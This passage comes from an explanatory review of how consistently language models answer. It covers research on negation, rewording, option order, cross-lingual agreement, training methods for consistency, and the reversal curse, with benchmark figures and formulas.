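Here *x*ₖ represents token *k*, α is the weight it receives and *W* is a matrix learned in training. Asher and Bhar (2024) emphasise in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* that "not" adds one more term to this sum, whereas in logic it reverses the whole claim. Kassner and Schütze found that replacing the subject, such as "Einstein" with "Newton", generally changed BERT's ranking of possible completions more than adding "not" did. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that GPT-Neo and OPT, two families of base models, also gave similar outputs with and without negation.

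There is evidence that some models register "not" internally. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. In Mistral 7B, the probes also worked on negated statements for most topics, and on statements joined by "and" or "or". The model's activity therefore contains at least some information about whether such statements are true, though a probe can't show whether the model uses it to answer.

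A third explanation is that models compute each answer separately and never compare it with the others. This follows from how the software works and explains why a contradiction goes uncorrected, but not why one of the answers was wrong. Repairs such as BeliefBank add the comparison from outside by giving the model its own related answers as context.

Asher and Bhar go further and argue that logical errors are unavoidable. A language model spreads a total probability of one over all possible strings of text. If μ(φ) is the probability of the string φ, then

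$$\mu(\phi) + \mu(\neg\phi) < 1$$

whenever any other string has a probability above zero. But the probabilities that a claim is true and that it is false must sum to exactly one. The weak point is that the argument treats the probability of writing a sentence as a degree of belief in it. A model is unlikely to write "Cats are mammals" at any given moment simply because there are so many other things to write. If someone asks whether cats are mammals and, separately, whether cats are not mammals, the two probabilities of "Yes" belong to different prompts. The proof doesn't prevent them from summing to one.

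### Knowing a rule and applying it

When a model contradicts itself across two sessions, it may lack the relevant fact or the logical rule, or it may have both and fail to apply the rule. Tests that put the premises and the question in one prompt help separate these cases. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B scored 0.03 for consistency when it had to rely on memory and 0.77 when the prompt contained the relevant facts, so supplying the facts removed much of its inconsistency without any instruction in logic. Random answers would score about 0.5, so the model's errors without the facts were systematic, as they would be if it answered yes to both a claim and its negation.

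Models can often recognise a contradiction when given both claims. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, and concluded that they could do so reliably. But this would be a poor test of logic alone if a low rating could reflect general implausibility.

The ratings seem to mix the two. In one response, which the paper considers broadly typical, the model reasoned that if the theory of evolution had been conclusively demonstrated, it was logical to conclude that the earth is not flat. It called the two claims contradictory and gave them a zero, although they are logically unrelated.

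Asher and Bhar give an example of a model that failed to apply a rule it was given. They told Llama 2 7B to answer "entailment" if a second sentence could not be false when the first was true. The sentences were "A young girl rides her bike" and "This little girl is riding her bike". The model concluded that the second could not be false, but then answered "neutral".

Gu and Chen's results also suggest that the main problem for stronger models is applying what they have learned about negation. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 answered every version correctly for 94% of the questions with stacked negations, up from 50%, so what it had learned was evidently sufficient when it worked through the steps. However, adding an instruction to think step by step made almost no difference to overall consistency.

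More reasoning also hurt GPT-5.4 on questions about "all" and "some", where the share of question groups it got entirely right fell from 92% to 20%. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of these 250 questions, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong. Some of these answers may have been pedantic rather than illogical, because "all A are B" implies "some A are B" only if there are any As.

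## Rewording, answer format and surrounding context

The simplest constraint on a model's answers is that two questions with the same meaning should get the same answer. A tester can check this by rewording a question, reordering its answer options, changing its layout, asking for a free answer instead of a choice, or putting unrelated text before it. The tester can also translate the question, though translation adds its own complications. If the answer changes, the model may be inconsistent, or the edit may have altered the question's meaning.

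### Paraphrase

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of consistency under rewording in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). Their test set, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, or about nine ways of stating each kind of fact. One relation links a television series to its network, and its patterns include "___ premiered on ___" and "___ originally aired on ___". The researchers filled in the subject, had models such as BERT complete the sentence from a list of candidates, and compared the top completions for every pair of patterns within a relation.

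BERT-large gave matching completions for about 61% of pairs of paraphrases. It got 48% of the facts right with one standard pattern, but only about 30% with every pattern, so more than a third of the facts it got right with the standard pattern depended on the wording. Models were more consistent on facts they got right. Further training on the paraphrases made BERT more consistent.

Current models are much less sensitive to ordinary rewording than earlier ones. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, for example, rewording a grade-school mathematics problem seldom changed GPT-4.1-mini's usual answer. Small changes to harder questions can still cause errors. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested 60 models on 1,171 exam questions, and the best performers scored lower on slightly altered versions.

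### The order of the options

Some models are biased toward certain positions in a list of options. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the right answer to the same position in every question of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. Meta's LLaMA 30B scored about 53% with the original order, 68% when the right answer was always A and 41% when it was always D. The researchers attributed most of the effect to a bias toward particular letters, because the effect shrank when they removed the letters.

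Testers can cancel out this preference by rotating the options and averaging the results. With four options, four rotations put each one in every position once. The average is a fairer estimate of what the model knows, but reported alone it hides the inconsistency. A user who asks the question once still gets an answer that depends on the order.

### Layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. For example, they might replace "Passage:" with "PASSAGE" and leave the passage itself alone. Llama 2 13B's accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between the best and worst of several layouts for the same task.

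That figure is an extreme case. With ten layouts per task, the median gap was about 7.5 points. A gap of that size requires at least 7.5% of a model's answers to change, and possibly many more, since answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong. Part of the gap may come from the rigid answer matching that *Flaw or Artifact?* criticised.

### Open and multiple-choice questions

A list of options gives a model information that an open question doesn't. In *Artifacts or Abduction?*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed models the options without the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat the strategy of always picking the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. A model can therefore choose the right option without being able to produce it.

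A model can give different answers to the open and multiple-choice versions of a question without contradicting itself, depending on the options. Suppose it says the capital of Australia is Sydney when asked openly, but picks Canberra from a list. The two answers conflict if Sydney was on the list. Otherwise, the model may have picked the best available option, as a person would.

Format matters even more for opinions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on statements from a popular political quiz that makes respondents choose a level of agreement. Models gave substantively different answers when they didn't have to choose, and their answers changed again when they could respond at length. A forced choice may produce an opinion that the model doesn't express in any other setting.

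### Generating an answer and judging it

A model can also reject an answer it has just given. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) used this example to introduce *generator-validator consistency* in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*. To measure this, one prompt asks the model for a right answer and a wrong answer to a question, and another shows it one of the two and asks whether that answer is right. The model is consistent if it says yes to the answer it offered as right, or no to the one it offered as wrong.

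Across six tasks, including arithmetic and trivia, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and Alpaca 30B 60% of the time. Random judgements would match half the time, so the chance-corrected scores are only 0.52 and 0.20. Both models are old, so these figures shouldn't be read as estimates for current ones.

The test doesn't show which of the two steps went wrong. A model that gives 16 as the sum of 7 and 8 and later accepts that answer counts as consistent, while one that later rejects it counts as inconsistent even though its second judgment is correct. When asked for a wrong answer, a model may also accidentally write a right one and then correctly accept it, which counts as a violation. The measure is still useful to developers who use models to check the output of other models, because it shows that a model that can answer a question can't necessarily grade the answer.

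### Where current models stand

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four versions each. Each model attempts the questions repeatedly and passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly every time.

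The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, at 92.4%. At least some of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time.

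Two features of the exam make it hard to say how much of the drop comes from rewording. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the versions within a family may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, so they are often different questions that need the same skill. Errors in visual perception also made up 73% of wrong answers, and misreading a picture is a different problem from being sensitive to phrasing. The failure rates are also higher than they would be for randomly chosen easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts.

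The results show that the remaining errors are mostly failures of reliability. The 12 models Kelly and colleagues highlight passed between 98.5% and 100% of families when one success in several attempts was enough. When every attempt had to succeed, the weakest of the 12 passed only 18.6%.

### Irrelevant text and what stability says about accuracy

Unrelated text can change a model's answer to a factual question, much as irrelevant notes can shift its forecasts. Wu and colleagues, who found that right answers tend to survive such additions, kept the added sentences on the topic of the question. For example, they told models that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career, then asked which EP Rosalía released in 2019. Their score, *cross-contextual consistency*, is

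$$C3(x) = 1 - D\Big(P(Y \mid x),\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(Y \mid \epsilon_i, x)\Big)$$

where *x* is the question, the εᵢ are the added sentences and *D* is a distance between 0 and 1. The first distribution covers the answers to the plain question, and the second averages over the versions with added text. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the right answer.

They compared it with three other signals: agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt, agreement between answers to paraphrased prompts, and the model's stated confidence. The table shows how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, averaged over 16 models. Guessing would give 50%.

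| Benchmark | Added text | Repeats | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 92% | 86% | 84% | 53% |
| Long factual answers (FActScore) | 87% | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 85% | 81% | 78% | 53% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 82% | 79% | 77% | 49% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72% | 64% | 63% | 54% |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 60% | 58% | 55% | 50% |

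Added text gives the best signal on every benchmark, but it beats simple repetition by only about four percentage points on average. Paraphrasing does slightly worse than repetition. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the models that write the paraphrases sometimes change the meaning.

Even when stability ranks answers well, most stable answers can be wrong. On SimpleQA, where the models rarely succeeded, Wu and colleagues ranked answers from most to least stable and measured the share of right answers up to each point in the list. These shares averaged 39%, well above the roughly 15% expected from a random order but low enough that a user who trusted the stable answers would often be misled. On SVAMP, where most answers were right, the average was 94%.

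Wu and colleagues also found questions on which models were stable and wrong, including a cluster in high-school statistics. They attribute these errors to misconceptions that models share. On other questions, especially in programming, models were accurate but unstable. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of these solutions. The models may instead have written different programs that were all correct, which would lower the stability score without any error.

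### Neighbouring facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, argue that repeating a question can make a fragile belief look secure. They took 995 questions that Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context, which reduced its accuracy to 33.8%. One question asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model always answered Marcelo Viana until it saw other supposed AI agents agree on Jacob Palis.

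Their alternative measure, *Neighbor-Consistency Belief*, tests whether a model also knows related facts. For each of 2,000 questions whose answers don't change over time, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote further questions about the person or thing that was the answer. Some concerned facts that the answer presupposes, some concerned its logical implications and some were only on the same theme. After automatic screening and checks by experts, an average of about eight neighbouring questions remained. The score is

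$$S = p^* \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i^{1/m}$$

where *p*\* is how often the model answers the original question correctly and *p*ᵢ is how often it answers neighbour *i* correctly. The second factor is a geometric mean, so one neighbour that the model never gets right brings the whole score down to zero, however well it does on the rest.

Xu and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly every time, and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. They added either wrong answers from other agents or true but irrelevant facts, such as statements about Leibniz before a question about Newton. The wrong answers from other agents lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 17.6% in the high group and 28.8% in the low group. The other three models showed similar gaps. When all the other agents gave the wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 81% in the high group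 and 62% in the low group. Just one agent giving the right answer improved accuracy markedly in both groups.

So a model is more likely to keep a right answer under interference if it also gets related facts right. This doesn't show that its beliefs form a connected structure. Someone who has read a lot about Viana will know more about his career and be harder to talk out of any one fact, and the same could be true of a model whose training data mentioned him more often. Users also can't rely on the measure to check whether an unfamiliar answer is right, because it requires an answer key and Xu and colleagues applied the test only to right answers.

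True statements about Leibniz give no reason to change an answer about Newton, so a model shouldn't change its answer because of them. But when several agents agree on a different answer, that is some evidence for it, at least if they are usually reliable. A model that adopts their answer isn't contradicting itself, though it may be too deferential.

### Public chatbots over time

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact had the same difficulty when it tested chatbots in 2026. Starting in February, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutral questions about online claims just before publishing a fact check, then asked again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. Some models later gave corrected answers and cited the charity's articles. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real.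 Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then generated the false claim that he was not mayor of New York.

A good system should correct a wrong answer after new evidence appears online, so this trial can't measure inconsistency by counting changed answers. The benchmark that followed is better suited to measuring it. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks in which staff asked leading models the same questions every day and graded the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. The charity counts a model as consistent if it gives "materially the same answer" over time and across wordings. Many answers were reliable and accurate, and models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. In one of these, a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

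The companies objected to how Full Fact had accessed the models in the first trial. OpenAI said the developer interface differs from the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. These objections are fair if the results are used to measure what most users see. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it and had published many of its fact checks, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered before then.

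### When a different answer is justified

Some questions have more than one right answer because they leave out a detail the answer depends on. Full Fact found that several models stated rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. If a model gives the English rule one day and the Scottish rule the next, each answer may be accurate for one part of the country, but both are flawed because they omit the difference. A model that always gave the English rule would be more consistent but no more helpful.

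A rewording can also change the question while keeping most or all of its words, as in "Did Brazil beat Germany?" and "Did Germany beat Brazil?" In subtler cases, it is harder to tell whether the question has changed, because people respond to connotation as well as logic. In a survey that Donald Rugg described in *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), 62% of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said that it should forbid them. A model trained on human writing may well follow the same pattern. Its answers would still conflict if "not allow" and "forbid" mean the same thing, but the cause would be an ordinary feature of English.

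When it is unclear whether two wordings of a question mean the same thing, a tester can ask the model. If it answers yes but gives different answers to the two wordings, and the question has a single right answer, then at least one of its three replies is wrong. If it answers no, the tester has to decide whether the wordings really differ in meaning or the model misread one of them.

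## The same question in different languages

A translated question keeps its meaning but may share no words with the original. *Cross-lingual consistency* is agreement among a model's answers to the same factual question in different languages. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 2 7B answered "Toronto" when they asked it in Chinese for the capital of Canada.

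A model can be equally accurate in two languages without being consistent between them. Suppose it answers 60% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Korean. These may be the same questions, but the model could also get only 20% right in both languages and the other 80% right in only one.

Accuracy is especially misleading if a test contains only true statements. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turned 500 facts from the database Wikidata into sentences in eight languages, then made false versions by replacing the subject or object. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 85% of the true statements in German and 88% in Korean. When the replacement object was plausible, it rejected 58% of the false statements in German but only 30% in Korean. Its high score on true Korean statements is therefore probably due in large part to a tendency to call Korean statements true. Qwen3 14B had the opposite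 tendency, accepting only 22% of true Korean statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the sentences and no person checked them, so awkward Korean may explain some of the errors.

### RankC

The simplest measure of agreement is the number of questions a model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. In the English and Korean example, this could be anything from 20% to 100%. However, the measure doesn't count the same wrong answer in both languages as agreement.

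Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, therefore proposed *RankC*, which needs no answer key. Each question comes with a list of candidate answers, about ten on average, translated into every language. The model's probabilities put the candidates in order, once for each language. Let P@*j* be the share of the top *j* candidates that the two orders have in common. For a set of questions *Q*, where question *i* has *N*ᵢ candidates, the score is

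$$\text{RankC} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} w_j\, P_i@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-j}}{e^{-1} + e^{-2} + \dots + e^{-N_i}}$$

The weights fall quickly, so the top answers matter most. In an example from the paper, a model has to name the original language of *The Godfather*. When asked in English, it ranks Italian first, then English, then Russian. When asked in Spanish, it still ranks Italian first but puts Russian ahead of English.

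| *j* | Weight | P@*j* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1/2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| **Total** | | | **0.88** |

The film is in English, so the model is wrong in both languages, but it still scores 0.88. If its order in Spanish had been English, Italian, Russian, it would have been right in Spanish but scored only 0.33.

With ten candidates, the first weight is about 0.63, so two languages with the same top answer to every question score at least that much. The base model BLOOM 3B averaged 0.25 across pairs of languages, so its top answers agreed on at most about 40% of questions.

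Across 53 languages and three models, RankC was higher for pairs of languages that shared more tokens (correlations of 0.69 to 0.74). Its correlation with belonging to the same language family was weaker (0.28 to 0.40). Qi and colleagues suspect that facts pass between languages mainly through shared pieces of words. When they edited BLOOM's weights so that it would complete the English sentence "Steve Jobs worked for" with "Microsoft" instead of "Apple", the change carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese, which had high RankC scores with English, but mostly not to Hungarian and Greek, which had low scores. Five other edits had the same pattern, though six edits to one model are a small sample.

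RankC requires a list of candidate answers. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) instead samples 20 free-form answers per fact, converts them into English and compares their distributions between languages. The answers of four newer models, including Llama 4 Maverick, were still unstable across languages.

### Where recall goes wrong

Researchers have a rough account of how a model answers a factual question in, say, Chinese. It first recognises the subject, such as Canada, from its Chinese name. It then recalls the fact using internal representations that different languages partly share. Finally, it produces the answer in Chinese.

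Much of the evidence comes from the *logit lens*. A network processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces token probabilities. The logit lens applies that final conversion to earlier layers, which roughly shows what the model would have answered at each point. In Llama 2 7B, Wang and colleagues found that the right answer started to rise in the ranking around layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. From layer 28, the English version fell while the other kept rising. In the example about Canada, "Ottawa" ranked first in the middle layers, and the Chinese word for Toronto overtook it only in the final ones. BLOOM's middle layers contained a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages, so the shared representations needn't be English.

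Wang and colleagues concluded that most failures occur in the last step. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) got a different result with Llama 3.2 3B. The right English answer ranked first in the middle layers for only 21.7% of the model's wrong answers. For the other 78.3%, the right answer never ranked first in any language.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues looked at questions that the model could answer in English, whereas Lu and colleagues counted all errors, including those on facts that the model may not know in any language. But missing knowledge can't explain all of the earlier failures, because the right English answer appeared in the middle layers much more often when the question was in English.

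Poor translation alone does not explain the failures in the last step. When Lu and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B to translate the answers, it got 56% right, but it gave only 21% of them correctly when answering the factual questions. They then calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on translation prompts and on factual questions, and added that difference to the model's activity while it answered. This raised the share of correct English intermediate answers that the model converted correctly from 40% to 68%.

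Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. For each pair of languages, they also asked the model to translate each fact's subject and answer in both directions. When all four translations were wrong, models gave the right answer in both languages for fewer than 10% of the facts.

Alignment was far from sufficient, however. Gemma 3 12B aligned over 99% of facts but answered only 64% correctly in both languages. It probably got about half of the remaining 36% wrong in both, because of the facts it got right in at least one language, it got 78% right in both. The alignment test is also lenient, because a model can pass it by translating "Buddhism" without recognising the country the question is about.

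A model that is good at Japanese will tend to be better at both translating Japanese names and answering Japanese questions, so the correlation alone doesn't show that recognising the subject helps. Liu and colleagues therefore added the subject's English name in brackets after the original one. Among facts a model got right in at least one language, this raised the share it got right in both from 39% to 55% for OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mostly on English, and from 78% to 83% for Gemma 3 12B.

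Large reasoning models have a similar problem, even though they usually reason in English whatever the language of the question. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) gave five of them questions about local facts, such as an English question about a Serbian monastery. They found that a model was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the question was in the same script as the fact's original language, after adjusting for the model, the origin of the question and how well the model read the language. Whether the two languages belonged to the same family made no significant difference.

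The researchers then started the model's reasoning with the key name in its original language. For Qwen3 235B, this raised accuracy on questions in a different script from 26.1% to 28.6% and left accuracy on the other questions at 32.7%. Failing to recognise names therefore seems to explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Some of it may not be due to a flaw in the model, because rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script.

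### Training for agreement across languages

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a model's answers in each language separately. Several newer methods compare the languages during training, which is a special case of consistency training. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared four methods on a set of 58,807 multiple-choice facts in 12 languages:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on the right answer in each language.
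- *Direct consistency optimization* (DCO), from *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), trains the model to prefer the same answers in the same order in every language. It doesn't need to know which answer is right.
- *CM-Align* uses the model's English answers as a guide for the other languages.
- *Reinforcement learning with pooled rewards* has the model answer each question in all 12 languages, eight times over.

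In the reinforcement learning method, an answer earns *r* = 1 if it is right, 0 if it is one of the wrong options and −0.5 if it is not an option at all. The total reward for a set of 12 answers is

$$R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} r_\ell + \mathbb{1}[\text{all 12 are right}]$$

A model that is right in 11 languages and picks a wrong option in the twelfth gets 11 points, while one that is right in all 12 gets 13, so the last correct answer earns two points instead of one. The method pools the rewards for a fact across languages and reinforces answers that do better than average. Facts on which every attempt earns the same reward have no effect on training, which therefore concentrates on those where the answers vary.

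The table gives the change in percentage points from each model's starting score. Accuracy is for the nine languages with the most training text. "Free recall" is accuracy on KLAR, Wang and colleagues' set of facts, where the model has to answer without a list of options.

| | Accuracy | RankC | Free recall, trained languages | Free recall, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 7B (mostly English)** | 46.7 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
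| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B (multilingual)** | 54.2 | 62.4 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

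No method comes first in every column, because each improves roughly what it trains. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to pick the right option and raises accuracy most. DCO aligns how the model ranks the options across languages, which RankC measures, but this may help little when there are no options to rank. CM-Align and reinforcement learning do best on free recall. English is a good guide for OLMo, which is much better in English than in its other languages, but less so for Qwen.

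DCO raised the share of facts that OLMo got right in all 12 languages from 1.7% to 6.4%, but it also raised the share with the same wrong answer in all 12 from 1.5% to 4.1%. Von Rad and colleagues report that most of the gain in free recall from reinforcement learning came from fewer incoherent answers, such as random numbers. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the model giving a coherent answer at all, rather than from transferring facts between languages.

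Training on more translated text didn't solve the problem. Before applying any of these methods, von Rad and colleagues trained the models further on talks translated into several languages. This lowered Qwen's free recall by 8.8 points in the languages used in that training and by 12.0 points in others.

### Do the gains carry over?

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared DCO with three other methods on three models and three benchmarks. DCO was the most reliable. DCO training on all the languages together raised RankC by 7 to 20 points in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy rose too.

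The alternatives depended more on how good their target answers were. One method trains the model towards the answer that most languages agree on, but that answer was right only 39–60% of the time, and the gains were small. Training towards the English answer raised Qwen 2.5's RankC by 21 points on factual completions such as names, but lowered accuracy by 13 points on common-sense questions with lettered options.

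Gains on one benchmark carried over only weakly to others. Training with DCO on factual completions barely changed RankC on MMMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions answered with A, B, C or D. Training on the common-sense questions, which also have lettered answers, raised it by 4 to 7 points. This suggests the models partly learned to rank letters more consistently, rather than to use the same knowledge in every language.

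A fourth method, INCLINE, changes the model's internal activity while it answers. When Qi and colleagues fitted it on factual completions and applied it to exam questions, the model Aya started giving the same letter for nearly every question. Its RankC rose by 26.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about chance level.

### When the answers should differ

A model's answers in different languages don't need to agree if the right answer depends on where the person is. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to leave a tip at a restaurant. The usual answer would be yes in English and no in Japanese. These answers don't contradict each other, because the question doesn't specify a country, much as the questions in Full Fact's tests didn't specify a part of the United Kingdom.

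When a question doesn't name a country, its language is only a rough guide to which one is meant. Someone who asks in Japanese may be visiting New York. If the question names the city, the answer should again be the same in every language. Qi and colleagues' 2023 paper cites a study which found that models often answer questions about a country better in a language other than its own.

Training for consistency could still push a model towards giving American answers in every language. To test this, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 with DCO on ordinary facts, then gave it questions whose right answers differ between English and Chinese or between English and Persian. Its accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points in any of the three languages. But the test had only 100 questions for the first pair and 60 for the second, so it could easily have missed a small loss.

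They also asked open questions about everyday life without naming a country. Accuracy in languages other than English fell in six of nine combinations of model and training data. Four of the six drops were about half a point or less, but Gemma 3 4B lost 2.2 points after training on factual completions and 4.3 points after training on common-sense questions. So the risk appears real for some models, and multiple-choice tests may not reveal it.

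## The reversal curse and facts that do not spread

A model can fail to recall a fact even in the language in which it learned it. For instance, a model trained on "A is B" doesn't thereby learn to answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Tom Cruise when asked who her son was.

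### Invented people and real parents

Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on facts about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description always came first. A third group appeared in both orders, in case this taught the model that such facts are reversible. Each fact came in 30 wordings per order. The researchers then tested the model on the first two groups, using new wordings.

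| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the answer had to match word for word, which is harder for a description than for a name. But strict matching doesn't explain the zeros. For the name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the right name and to a random one, and found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four model sizes.

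To test facts about real people, researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It identified 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent, it named the child in only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Because the pairs include only parents GPT-4 had already named, the 33% should be compared with 100%, not 79%.

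This second experiment is weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts appeared in which order in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Recall fails, but inference doesn't

Given three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size correctly reversed a fact stated in the prompt 97–100% of the time. The reversal curse is therefore a failure to recall a fact from the weights in an order not seen in training, rather than an inability to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

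Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on a larger scale in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They put all the celebrity facts into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which then got nearly all the reversals right. After training on the same facts, the model scored close to zero on a test with four candidate names, where guessing would give 25%. It did worse than guessing because it always chose names it had learned to produce during training.

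The result was similar but weaker for syllogisms. The model inferred "All troff are yomp" from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" more reliably when the premises were in the prompt than when it had been trained on them.

Training alone produced some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure, here 110 categories with shared properties. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts can help a model make the reverse connection indirectly. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may connect eagles with birds through wings.

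A reversal failure isn't always a contradiction. If a model names Cruise's mother but says it doesn't know who her son is, its answers are incomplete but compatible. They conflict only if it denies that Cruise is her son. GPT-4's 33% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Why the return path stays untrained

Training on a sentence that puts A before B raises log *p*(B | A). The update depends on how well the model predicted B from A, and it never requires the model to predict A from B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update adds information about B to the model's representation of A, without adding information about A to its representation of B.

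Another possible explanation is that the model doesn't understand the relation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this by training small models from scratch on invented families. A model that has read only that A is the father of B must know that "father" and "son" are inverse relations to answer "Who is the son of A?", but the question still runs from A to B. With suitable training, the models answered over 95% of such questions correctly. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question ran from B to A, even though the models had learned how the relations are connected.

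### A proof for a small model

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that forward facts alone aren't enough in a simple case. Their model has a single layer and reads a name *s* and a relation *r*, such as "Alice" and "husband". It gives every possible answer a score:

$$\text{scores}(s, r) = \tfrac{1}{2} W z_s + \tfrac{1}{2} W z_r$$

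Here *z* is the vector that represents a word and *W* is the matrix that training adjusts. The proof assumes that the model always attends equally to the name and the relation, that every name has its own independent vector, and that the vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband".

Many matrices would answer the training questions correctly. Gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest *nuclear norm*, a measure of a matrix's size that tends to be smaller for simple patterns. The proof assumes that only one of these matrices has the smallest norm. The *margin* is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. After training on husbands only, the margin between Bob's wife, Alice, and every other wife is exactly zero. Similarly, in GPT-3 the right name was no likelier than a random one.

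Ma and colleagues then add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an *identity bridge*. These carry no information about who is married to whom, but they make the margin positive. A stripped-down case with one couple and no relation words shows why:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

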